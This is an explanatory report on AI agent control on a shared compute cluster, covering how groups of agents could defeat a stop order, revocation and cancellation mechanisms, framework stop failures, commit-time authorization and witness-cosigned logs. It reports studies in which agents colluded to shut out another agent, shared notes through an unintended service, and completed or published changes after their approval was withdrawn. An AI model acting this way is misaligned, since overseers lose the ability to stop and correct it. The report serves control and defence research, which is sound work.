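One agent with all of a group's permissions could do exactly what the group can do, because the model's rules depend on the state of the system and never on who is acting. Dividing the permissions among five agents therefore didn't create the danger, but it made the danger harder to notice because reviewers approved the agents one at a time. The division would protect the system only if some rules depended on who was acting. For example, a rule that stopped an agent from benefiting from a record it wrote itself would have prevented the mistake with North's forecast.

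### Reviewing all the agents together

Sahoo and Shenk want reviewers to assess the whole population of agents together with the full set of emergency powers on offer. Harrison and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out for a finite model, and Sahoo and Shenk's model has only 36 states that the agents can reach from the baseline. But the work grows quickly with the number of agents, since five agents can form 31 groups and 20 can form more than a million. Sahoo and Shenk don't say how large a system their method could handle.

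Such a review would delay legitimate work. If East wanted to add an agent for a new laboratory, the reviewers would have to check it in combination with every existing agent and repeat the check whenever anyone's permissions changed. The universities could reduce the delay by approving standard sets of permissions in advance, but only for combinations they had already examined.

Reviewers also have to decide which starting conditions to consider. When Sahoo and Shenk checked each agent separately, starting from the baseline, they found no way to defeat the stop. When they repeated the check from six plausible starting states, they found that one agent could defeat it alone if earlier events had already met certain conditions. They found this only because they had thought to include those states.

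### Expiry dates and emergency roles

A record left over from an earlier task can take the place of a permission. If an agent needs another agent to mark a job as urgent, an old urgent mark works just as well. Sahoo and Shenk prove that, in their basic model, the number of further permissions needed to defeat the stop can't rise as such records accumulate. They therefore want any state that outlasts a task to have a defined purpose and an expiry date.

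OpenAI's test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face has been cited as a real case of agents sharing stored information. Agents in separate evaluations used a shared service as a message board, where they left notes and pooled their work. Nobody had set the service up for that purpose, but the agents could write to it, find each other's notes and rely on them still being there.

Expiry also removes information that agents need for legitimate work. North's scheduling agent might have noted that one researcher's jobs crash on certain machines. If the note expires, the agent may send the researcher's next job to the same machines and waste a night of computing.

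Emergency roles should expire too, and Sahoo and Shenk would let only a different principal renew them. In their model, the identity agent can by itself extend an emergency role after the emergency ends, a fault that even a review of each agent separately would catch. Requiring someone else to renew the role fixes this, but it could interrupt a genuine repair if that person is asleep or cut off from the network. They acknowledge that a system requiring several approvals for every urgent action may fail at its purpose.

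To limit these interruptions, they recommend narrow emergency powers instead of one switch that changes many policies at once. Each power would have a purpose, a maximum duration, a named issuer and an independent reviewer. At the hosting firm, for example, an engineer might get authority for six hours to move jobs out of an overheating hall, but no power over accounts or budgets.

Agents also shouldn't be able to declare their own work critical. In the model, this restriction requires one human approval for each new defence workload that needs priority. It keeps the stop from failing if the workload isn't yet classified as critical, but doesn't reliably do so if it already is.

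### Stop orders that agents can't change

A control plane's automatic restarts are useful after a crash but can undo a deliberate stop. Sahoo and Shenk therefore want each stop order kept in a register that operational agents can't write to. Every controller would have to check the register before restarting a workload. The order would also cover copies of the workload and successors under other names, and it would stay in force until an authorised person released it.

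To apply an order to a successor, the controllers need to know where each workload came from. The strictest rule would be to refuse to run anything without a recorded origin, but that would also block legitimate jobs started while the recording system was down or before it existed. On the universities' cluster, a researcher with an old but harmless job might have to prove where it came from before running it again.

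Controllers also need a rule for when they can't reach the register. Failing closed means refusing to restart a workload when they can't confirm that it is allowed. Sahoo and Shenk illustrate the cost with a legitimate job that must restart within two rounds, an artificial unit of time:

| Rule while the register is unavailable | Unavailable for one round | Unavailable for two or three rounds |
|---|---|---|
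| Restart everything | Legitimate job on time; stopped workload can restart | Legitimate job on time; stopped workload can restart |
| Restart nothing | Legitimate job on time; stopped workload stays stopped | Legitimate job late; stopped workload stays stopped |
| Refuse only workloads that could be under a stop order | Legitimate job on time; stopped workload stays stopped | Legitimate job on time; stopped workload stays stopped |

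The last rule avoids the conflict only if controllers can tell the two kinds of workload apart without the register. Otherwise, it delays the legitimate job as long as restarting nothing would. Labelling jobs in advance might help if the agents can't change the labels.

Sahoo and Shenk show that, with all these protections and limits on emergency roles in place, no group of agents can violate any of the six control properties in their model. This holds from all six starting states and under every combination of the four failures they considered, which include losing the register. The result doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the register or falsifies a workload's origin.

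The hosting firm may have a financial reason to resist such a register. If its contracts reward availability, it has an incentive to restart everything quickly. Sahoo and Shenk therefore want contracts to give stop orders precedence and to set availability targets that allow for the resulting downtime.

A stop order that no agent can override also strengthens whoever issues it. Sahoo and Shenk warn that an incumbent government could use the same safeguards to make its security systems more obedient and harder for courts or legislatures to check. They recommend that no single office hold the stop orders, the independent evidence and the recovery system. A hosting firm that held all three would be closer to total authority than before.

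### A separate path to recovery

If a stop fails, the people responsible have to find out and be able to act. Sahoo and Shenk want these people's evidence about what is running to come from collectors with separate credentials and, where possible, separate networks and power. They also want a recovery login that doesn't depend on the ordinary identity system.

These systems cost money, and some of the evidence may be confidential. A separate recovery login also gives attackers another valuable target. In the model, the login doesn't help without independent evidence, because officials who see only a record of their original order don't know they need to use it.

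Even with both, officials could stop the workload again but couldn't keep it stopped. They also had to withdraw the continuity agent's authority to restart workloads, either before they halted this one or at the same moment. Otherwise, the agents could restart it before the withdrawal took effect. Withdrawing that authority has a substantial drawback, because the continuity agent can then no longer restore any other workload, including essential ones. The universities would need staff who had practised restarting those jobs by hand.

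### Would real agents combine their permissions?

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in a setting much like a shared cluster. Agents A, B and C shared one GPU. Each had a two-part job that needed 10 hours, but only 20 hours were available at the low price. An agent that finished one part could move another agent to the front of the queue while going to the back itself.

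Agent A used this rule in four of six trials and never chose B. In some logs, it described its choice as making C an ally. When using the rule was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all the cheap hours, and B couldn't afford to finish. An $80 fee made the alliance temporary and reduced these failures. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate against B, and every move was within the rules.

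This is evidence that agents can use permitted actions to shut out another party, but it comes from only a few trials of a game that made an alliance profitable. B was already next in line, so A would have gained nothing by promoting it. The test also didn't compare the group with a single agent that had all the permissions, so it doesn't show whether dividing the permissions made the outcome more or less likely.

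Sahoo and Shenk propose comparing a single agent that has every permission with several agents that divide the same permissions among them, in a simulated system with no connection to live machines. Both versions would have the same total budget, information and tasks. A stop would count as successful only if independent records showed that every copy of the workload had stopped in time and that none had restarted without authorisation during a follow-up period. Each dangerous scenario would have a legitimate counterpart, such as a maintenance stop that the agents are supposed to reverse, so that a system couldn't get a perfect score by refusing every restart.

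Without running any agents, researchers could also take the permissions from a deployed platform, much as Chen and colleagues did for coding tools, and compare a review of single agents with a review of all the groups. If single-agent reviews that covered every plausible starting state missed nothing on real platforms, there would be much less reason to do the group review.

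## Can authority be withdrawn while an agent is working?

Reviewing all the agents together may reveal a set of permissions too dangerous to leave in place. Someone then has to revoke a permission, possibly while an agent is using it. How well this works depends on where the system checks permissions and how quickly the revocation gets there.

### Four ways to take authority back

One way to withdraw authority from a working agent is to put the intermediate record described earlier between its token and the resource. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (1974) examined the conflict between letting people pass access on freely and being able to revoke it later. The record allows both, since destroying it disables every copy of the token, including copies the owner never knew about. But every use has to go through the record, and if the machine that holds it fails,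 nobody can reach the resource.

A revocation list records which tokens the issuer has cancelled, without changing the tokens themselves. Each service checks the list before accepting a token. This works only if the service's copy of the list is current. A service that downloads the list every ten minutes may accept a cancelled token for up to ten minutes. If it can't download the list, it has to either accept tokens it can't check or refuse all tokens.

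A lease is a grant that lapses after a set term unless the issuer renews it, so the issuer can revoke it without sending a message. This works even when the network is down, provided the service's clock is right, but the holder keeps the authority until the term ends.

An issuer can revoke many grants at once by using an epoch number. Each grant includes the epoch number that was current when the grant was issued. To revoke them all, the issuer raises the number, and services then refuse any grant with a lower one. Holders who should keep their authority need new grants. A service will continue to accept the old grants until it receives the new number.

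### How long a credential should last

A shorter lifetime limits how long a withdrawn credential keeps working, but it makes the agents more dependent on the issuer. Suppose that each agent renews its token halfway through the token's life:

| Token lifetime | Longest use after withdrawal | Renewals per agent per day | Issuer outage that agents can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 576 | 2.5 minutes |
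| 1 hour | 1 hour | 48 | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 2 | 12 hours |

North's agent can spend its whole monthly budget in an afternoon, so a token that lasts a day gives little protection. But with five-minute tokens, a three-minute fault at the issuer could halt agents at all three universities, and the issuer could halt them deliberately by going offline. North could reasonably use short-lived tokens for spending and longer-lived ones for reading the queue. The same trade-off would apply to chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence.

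Permits with very short lifetimes can also expire before workers use them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested single-use permits that expired after 100 milliseconds. When 16 workers shared one program, almost none of their operations finished in time, because the median delay between receiving a permit and using it was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of operations on separate targets then finished. Clock errors can also make a permit last longer than intended. If each of two machines' clocks may be wrong by up to ε, a permit with a lifetime of τ can remain usable for as long as τ + 2ε.

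### One task after its approval ends

Suppose that at 14:00 Dana approves a run on interview recordings for her study. North's agent submits a job to the cluster's queue, gives the vendor's purchasing agent a narrowed token, and reserves four machines at the cloud company for 14:30. At 14:10, Dana learns that her university's ethics committee has suspended the study, so she withdraws her approval.

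| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:10 | Dana cancels the task, and the agent's runtime acknowledges the cancellation. |
| 14:11 | The hosting firm's administrator ends the agent's process and revokes its login token. The dashboard shows that the agent has stopped. |
| 14:18 | The job reaches the front of the queue and starts. The scheduler checked the agent's login when it accepted the job at 14:02 and doesn't check again. |
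| 14:25 | The purchasing agent orders €300 of storage. Its token comes from the cloud company, not the cluster, and is valid until 15:00. |
| 14:30 | The reservation takes effect. Four machines start, copy the recordings and begin charging North. |

A dashboard can correctly show that an agent has stopped while the agent's task continues. Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to explain why the three usual remedies fall short. Cancelling a task shows only that somebody received the request. Ending a process stops one program but not the work it has already handed to other machines. Revoking a token disables one credential but leaves in place any others derived from it, permissions that a service has cached, and work that a service has already accepted.

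How much a cancellation achieves also depends on timing. A system can usually discard a task that an agent has only proposed, but a task that a service has accepted may persist in a queue. A running task may already have delegated credentials to others, and a task that is nearly done may finish before the cancellation arrives.

### What MCP and A2A guarantee about cancellation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools, makes cancellation optional. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), a program that no longer needs a result should notify the server, which should then stop work, free the resources it was using and send no response. The server may ignore the notice if the request is unknown, has already finished or can't be cancelled.

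The cancellation notice may also arrive too late, and under the standard, the sender should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels. An agent could therefore try to cancel an order, fail to stop it, and discard the confirmation that it went through. Over a web connection, disconnecting counts as cancelling, so a network fault can cancel work that nobody wanted to stop.

For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension in which the server immediately returns a reference number that the agent can use to check progress or request cancellation. Zhu and Wang point out that this cancellation is also cooperative, so a change in the task's status doesn't prove that the underlying work has ended.

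A2A, or Agent2Agent, is a standard that agents use to hand tasks to one another. According to *Airlock* (2026), an operator using version 1.0 can cancel tasks only one at a time. If the purchasing agent had split Dana's order among 20 suppliers' agents, somebody would have had to find and cancel 20 tasks. The system attempts each cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". The operator also can't block an action just before it takes effect or roll it back afterwards. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks, says to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, but this doesn't guarantee that the task will have no further effects.

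These rules are sensible for communication between companies, since neither standard can undo a payment made on another company's machines. Operators may still take "cancelled" on a screen as a guarantee that neither standard gives.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Most developers build agents with a framework, a ready-made runtime that provides the agent's loop, tools, and controls such as approval, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The main tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

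The most serious fault can arise when a framework runs several actions from one step at the same time. If one action needs approval, the framework pauses only that action and continues the others. By the time a person rejects the request, another action they meant to prevent may already have happened.

| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats when work resumes | Action completes after cancellation | Action completes despite a time limit |
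|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | No result | Yes | Yes |

In the five Python frameworks (all but LangGraph.js), the failures after cancellation involved tools running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework didn't interrupt. In three of these frameworks, Khan also tested tools written so that Python could interrupt them, and those stopped properly. A person pressing "cancel" couldn't tell which kind of tool was running. The mixed results for repeated actions and time limits suggest that better designs are possible. For example, the OpenAI framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

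Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 scheduled for a later step. The approval request therefore holds back only the actions that follow it. Responding faster wouldn't stop actions in the same step, because they finish before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject them.

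This matters in practice only if models propose such combinations. Four models were tested with LangGraph on three tasks likely to produce them, and an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. LangGraph carried out the risky combination every time a model proposed it.

The 18% rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because Khan chose the tasks. In customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, two models never combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup in 71 opportunities, although GPT-4o sometimes grouped two sensitive actions. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent consequences, such as deploying a program and notifying people, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. The danger seems to depend more on the task than on how cautious the model is.

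Khan found 13 matching incidents in public bug reports. Six involved repeated actions, two involved cancellation, and five concerned parallel approvals. None of the reports on parallel approvals described an action that went ahead while a person was deciding.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program outside the framework to which every action must apply before it takes effect. Each action has a label that combines its run with a name for the action, and the label stays the same if the framework repeats it. The gate applies its rules in order:

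1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs an approval that nobody has given yet, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With the gate in place, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate added about a millisecond to each write. But it controls only the tools that developers connect to it, so a tool they forgot would act unchecked. Khan also tested confining tools so that the gate was the only network address they could reach. A forgotten tool then failed with an error, which a developer would notice. SoundGate can't recall an action it has released, and it doesn't help a person decide what to approve.

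*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a design in which a stop prevents any more tools from starting, withdraws open approval requests, and stops helper agents. Its tests cover these three requirements, but telling the model only what is true after a stop remained an open problem. For example, if a stop closes an approval request, the model may read that somebody denied it when nobody did.

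### Checking again at the commit point

The job that started at 14:18 had passed a check at 14:02, when Dana's approval was still valid. A second check just before the job started would have caught the withdrawal. The best place for such a check is the commit point, the last moment at which a system can refuse an action before its effect becomes lasting. The check and the action also have to form one indivisible step, because otherwise somebody could withdraw the approval between them.

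Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about products that acted without valid approval, all for faults that the vendors had since fixed. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one of these, a user of OpenClaw approved a script, something rewrote the script, and OpenClaw ran the new version. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. In one of these, the approval was for transferring a file to one machine, but the file went to another. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such faults are across products.

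Santos-Grueiro's rule, *commit-time authorization*, requires one approval for which all of these are true at the commit point:

- The approval is still live and covers the whole action.
- The facts it relied on, such as the version of a file, are still current.
- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
- The action about to happen is exactly the one approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the path through which the request came, such as a branch of the agent's work.

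The system must check that the same approval is both live and issued for the current version. Suppose somebody gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and approval 4 covers the same change at that version. Somebody then revokes approval 4, but approval 3 remains live. If the system checks the two conditions separately, both will pass, because approval 3 is live and the evidence attached to approval 4 is for version 8. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, but no live approval covers a change to version 8.

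The rule requires one approval that meets every condition (∃J ∀c, where J is an approval and c is a condition). The careless check tests only that each condition is met by some approval, which may be a different one each time (∀c ∃J). Santos-Grueiro enforces the stronger rule by requiring each piece of evidence to be labeled with the approval it belongs to. If a second approval meets every condition by itself, the action may still go ahead. The case in which different approvals meet different conditions comes from a constructed test, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

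Checking approval and acting in a single indivisible step is harder when one organisation holds the approval and another carries out the action. North's server records whether Dana has withdrawn approval, but the cloud company starts the machines. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use permit for the exact action, and the other service uses it up as it acts. If Dana withdraws approval after North has issued the permit, the permit still works until it expires. Cancelling it immediately would require the two services to coordinate at the moment of the action.

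The extra software added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Competition for the same resource created more overhead. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at once, only one succeeded, because the first change gave the ticket a new version and invalidated the other 15 permits. Those refusals are correct, but workers would have to repeat many requests on a busy shared record.

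### What agents do when their approval disappears

A well-behaved agent might notice a withdrawal and stop without these mechanisms. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through a run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make.

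| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could ask for the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's cyber safeguards blocked some of the requests. Some failures in the first column were unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. But the models also missed most of the changes they could have found. Telling the agent about the change worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but the other models used it much less. Most of Qwen's failures in the middle column happened because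 it sent its own change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it.

In a second experiment, agents fixed bugs in real software and published the result. Santos-Grueiro silently revoked permission to publish to the live version after the agent had read the approval. Ordinary publication checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, and under it GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 revoked changes. All 12 passed their software tests, so they would have counted as successes if judged by tests alone. When the system checked the approval at the commit point, none of the 12 reached the live version. The agents published 11 to a separate staging site, for which they had permission, and stopped in the remaining case. The system with this check also published all 12 changes whose approval was still valid.

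The result of 12 against none follows almost directly from the design, because a system that never checks the approval can't refuse a revoked one. The useful findings are that none of these agents asked for the status before first trying to publish, and that most of them found a permitted alternative when the system refused. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

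Strict checks can also block legitimate work. In a separate test with LangChain, another agent framework, the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. The system refused three or four writes per model for this reason. A narrower policy would fix that, but somebody has to work out which facts each approval depends on, and missing one would let unauthorised changes through.

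### Establishing that nothing is left

A check at the commit point covers one action at one service. Dana also wants to know whether anything can still happen anywhere because of the approval she withdrew. Zhu and Wang call the state in which nothing can *root-scoped quiescence*. The root is the original source of authority, in this case Dana's approval, and quiescence means that it can no longer cause any new lasting effect. For Dana's task, their method would work like this:

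1. **Cut.** North permanently retires the approval's epoch number, so nobody can issue or delegate anything more under it. In the same step, North fixes the list of services that might hold work from the approval and the list of messages already sent under it.
2. **Fence.** Each service learns of the cut and begins refusing new actions under the old number. The scheduler would refuse to start Dana's job, and the cloud company would refuse the purchasing agent's order.
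3. **Account for earlier work.** If North made the cut at 14:10 and the cloud company installed its fence at 14:12, the company might have accepted an order at 14:11. That order stands, but the company has to issue a receipt showing that it came before the fence.
4. **Account for messages.** Every message on North's list needs exactly one final answer: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
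5. **Combine the reports.** A separate program, the verifier, checks the services' signed reports against the two lists.

Without the fourth step, every service could accurately report that it had no work left while a message was still in transit. For example, the cluster's queue might report that it is empty just before North's message arrives, and the sender might report that it has nothing outstanding just after sending it. The method tracks the identity of each message because a count could miss errors that cancel out, such as one lost message and one duplicate.

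The verifier gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the approval can't cause any new effect at the listed services. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something specific that is still live, such as a job that hasn't ended. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Neither of the other verdicts can change to "quiescent" without new evidence, however much time passes. If the cloud company didn't answer, the verdict on Dana's task would be "indeterminate", even if nothing had happened for a week.

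### Work that somebody else also authorised

Suppose the queued job also cleans recordings for Omar, a researcher at West whose own study has a valid approval. Stopping everything that came from Dana's request would stop Omar's work too. But if the job kept running, it would still be using Dana's withdrawn authority.

Zhu and Wang record every minimal set of approvals that would justify each job, and which of those sets the job is using. If the sets are {Dana} and {Omar}, either approval is enough, so a job using Dana's approval can continue after she withdraws it, but only once an explicit step has checked Omar's approval and switched the job to it. The job must stay the same and can't gain wider effects. If the only set is {Dana, Omar}, the job needs both approvals and has to end when Dana withdraws hers.

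This stops an administrator from shutting down other people's valid work by revoking one approval. It also stops an agent from keeping withdrawn authority by attaching somebody else's name to it. The switch has to be a fresh decision because Omar may have approved cleaning the recordings but not sending them to outside machines.

### How far the evidence goes

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the results they had specified beforehand. The most informative cases show the effect of the fence. In each, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the system accepted the late action in both trials. With a cut but no fence, it accepted the action in the only trial. With both a cut and a fence, it refused the action in both trials, and in two further cases involving a restart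 and a program that had started before the cut. A separately written checker gave the same results on all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered.

These tests ran on one machine with harmless stand-ins for real actions, and no outside company took part. They show that the implementation follows the rules in those cases. For services in general, Zhu and Wang rely on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a fence, and that the services report honestly. On the universities' cluster, the hosting firm's administrator would run the scheduler's fence and could remove it, which the proof doesn't cover.

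Even with a safe method, the verifier may never be able to confirm that the task has stopped if one service is permanently unreachable. The organisation would then have to decide for itself whether to isolate that service or accept the uncertainty.

### What revocation can't reach

Revocation applies only to future actions. If the cloud company charged North for the first hour before its fence went up, withdrawing Dana's approval doesn't return the money. Somebody has to request a refund, which is a new action that needs its own authority. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that people have already read.

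Withdrawing authority can't recall information either. By 14:31 the four machines have copied the recordings. North can ask the cloud company to delete them but can't take back what anybody has seen. The agent's own notes may also contain parts of the interviews. This is a reason to check more strictly before releasing data than before starting a computation, which somebody can usually interrupt.

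Some services provide no way to enforce a withdrawal. They may accept an order but offer no means of blocking it later, no expiry and no reliable record of whether it has finished. Zhu and Wang show that no outside observer can always tell whether such an order has ended or will still go through, because the two cases can look exactly the same from outside. If North thinks it may need to change its mind, it has to check whether the service can enforce a withdrawal before its agent places the order.

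## What does a witness to the use of power add?

Zhu and Wang's method for confirming that Dana's task has ended relies on each service to report honestly. The hosting firm's administrator could let Dana's job run, report that it never started, and edit the scheduler's log to match. A witness is an independent party that checks or countersigns a record of how somebody used their authority, without holding that authority. If East's security officer were a witness, they couldn't stop the job but could make the false report hard to maintain, provided any later edits to the log can be detected.

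### Hash chains

A hash chain reveals editing because each entry's fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If e₁ to e₄ are four log entries and H is a hash function, then

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) and h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄).

Altering e₂ changes h₂, which changes h₃ and h₄. The administrator could recompute all three, so the chain is useful only if somebody outside the firm has kept a copy of h₄. If East's officer saves the latest value every evening, the administrator can't alter, delete or reorder the earlier entries without producing a value that differs from the saved one.

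Checking a chain is slow, however, because the officer needs every entry after e₂ to confirm that e₂ is in the log. There may be millions of these entries, many about North's and West's research.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes in pairs, which makes much shorter proofs possible. Suppose the log contains these entries:

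- e₁: North's agent submits a job.
- e₂: The administrator registers a new phone for East's security officer.
- e₃: Somebody uses that phone to approve a change to a permissions template.
- e₄: West's agent cancels North's job.

The firm hashes each of the four entries to get a, b, c and d. It then computes p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d) and the root, H(p ‖ q). It signs the root and gives it to all three universities.

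To prove that e₂ is in the log, the firm sends East the entry with a and q. East computes b from the entry, p from a and b, and the root from p and q. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log, and East doesn't need to read the other three entries. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

East can also check that the firm hasn't rewritten earlier entries. If East saved the root when the log had two entries, that root is p. The firm sends q, and East checks that H(p ‖ q) equals the new root. If the log had three entries instead, the old root was H(p ‖ c). The firm then sends p, c and d, and East uses them to rebuild both the old root and the new one.

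These proofs cover only what the firm wrote down. They don't show that an entry is true, or that the firm recorded everything that happened.

### Certificate Transparency

For more than a decade, Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees to monitor certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. A browser connecting to a bank relies on a certificate from one of these authorities to confirm that it hasn't reached an impostor. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that an attacker who compromises any one of hundreds of authorities can issue false certificates for any site. Attackers have used this weakness to impersonate popular websites.

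Under Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs. A log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack these promises. A browser can't check whether a bank requested a certificate issued for its site, so the bank reads the logs, or pays a monitoring service to do so, and looks for certificates it never requested.

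The same division of work would suit the cluster. The officer knows which phones are genuine, so East could run a monitor that looks for new devices in the officer's name. Certificates are public, but a log of the cluster's jobs would reveal what each university's researchers were doing. If the firm showed each university only its own entries, East's monitor would miss a phone that the administrator had filed under routine maintenance. One compromise would be to record changes to accounts and rules in a log that all three universities can read, and jobs in a separate log.

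Monitoring detects a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and by then an attacker may have used it. Syta and colleagues add that a browser must contact the logs to check them directly, which delays the page and may reveal which sites the user visits. An attacker who controls the user's internet connection can also block the check.

### Two versions of one log

The hosting firm could also keep two logs and leave the new phone out of the one it shows East. Each log would have its own root, and every proof from either log would be valid. East would discover the deception only by comparing its root with North's or West's. Security engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. According to Syta and colleagues, an attacker who secretly stole the keys of one certificate authority and two logs could deceive a chosen victim this way, even if the logs' operators were honest.

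Witness cosigning makes it harder for a firm to show different versions of its log to different people. Before the firm publishes a root, it sends the root to a group of witnesses. Each witness checks that the new root extends the last one it signed, then adds its signature. Anyone who relies on the log accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. An honest witness signs only one version, so the firm can't get two versions accepted unless some witnesses cheat.

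The number of witnesses who would have to cheat depends on how many signatures are required. If a root needs signatures from k of n witnesses, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, all of whom would have to sign both versions.

| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (k) | Smallest overlap | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Offline witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
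| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the three universities were the only witnesses, they would have to either trust one another completely or stop whenever one of them was offline. Adding a fourth witness, such as a research funder, avoids both problems. In general, tolerating f dishonest participants, who may also refuse to respond, takes 3f + 1 participants in total. With more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 could collude and still be unable to create a split view.

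Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow, so Syta and colleagues designed a protocol called CoSi that arranges the witnesses in a tree. The authority sends its statement down the tree, and the protocol combines the witnesses' replies into one signature, typically under 100 bytes, that also records any missing witnesses. Anyone can check the signature without contacting another computer, so the check works even if an attacker controls the network.

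In tests of CoSi with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. The largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Collecting signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency server took a 315-line code change.

The large tests, run on a research testbed, show that the computation is manageable, but not that thousands of organisations would keep their servers running and remain independent. A cluster with four witnesses wouldn't need CoSi, because ordinary signatures work well for groups of that size. It would be harder to find four parties that the hosting firm couldn't pressure or deceive all at once.

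### Uses for chips, models and agents

CoSi's prototypes handled timestamps and website certificates, not AI systems. Syta and colleagues also suggest using cosigning for software updates, because a government might force a vendor to send a doctored update to particular users. Chip firmware carries the same risk. If chips accepted only firmware that enough witnesses had signed, the maker couldn't secretly send one customer a special version. The witnesses wouldn't need to understand the firmware, as long as they refused to sign two different files with the same version number.

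Witnesses could also sign a hash of a model's weights. This would help a customer who downloads the model, but a customer who uses it over a network can't see which weights produced an answer. Checking this would require a signed statement from the provider's chips.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for agents in which each agent holds its own credentials, while a shared register records the agents' identifiers and any revocations. The register is typically a blockchain, a log that many machines copy and check. It could show that North had revoked its agent's credential by a certain time, but it wouldn't by itself show what the agent had done with the credential before then.

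### Recording, signing and refusing

A witness's power depends on what happens without its signature. Suppose the administrator wants to change a permissions template:

| What the witness does | Minimal sufficient coalition for the change | What the witness can block |
|---|---|---|
| Records the change afterwards | {administrator} | Nothing |
| Must sign first, and has agreed to sign any properly recorded change | {administrator, witness} | Any change, by breaking the agreement or going offline |
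| Must sign first, and may refuse a change it considers harmful | {administrator, witness} | Any change, within the rules |

A witness who only records changes to the template has no authority over it. If a change can't take effect without the witness's signature, the witness has some authority, whatever it has promised. AuthorityLens would score that authority as 1/2 for this outcome whether or not the witness had a right to refuse, because it measures what a principal could do, not what it has agreed to do.

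Requiring three signatures from four witnesses reduces each one's power. The smallest coalition then consists of the administrator and three witnesses, so each member scores 1/4. Two witnesses are needed to block a change. A witness with a right of veto is an approver and has the drawbacks of any second party.

In practice, recording can be hard to distinguish from refusing. CoSi's witnesses don't have to judge whether a certificate is genuine, but they may withhold their signatures from one that breaks a published policy. The authority chooses the witnesses and publishes the list. If the hosting firm could change that list unnoticed, it could replace any witness that caused trouble.

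### Records that never reach the log

A log can also fail without any dishonesty. Jing's system for supervising an agent recorded every stage of every action when the tests ran one at a time. When several programs wrote to the log at once, Jing found that some of the records silently disappeared:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
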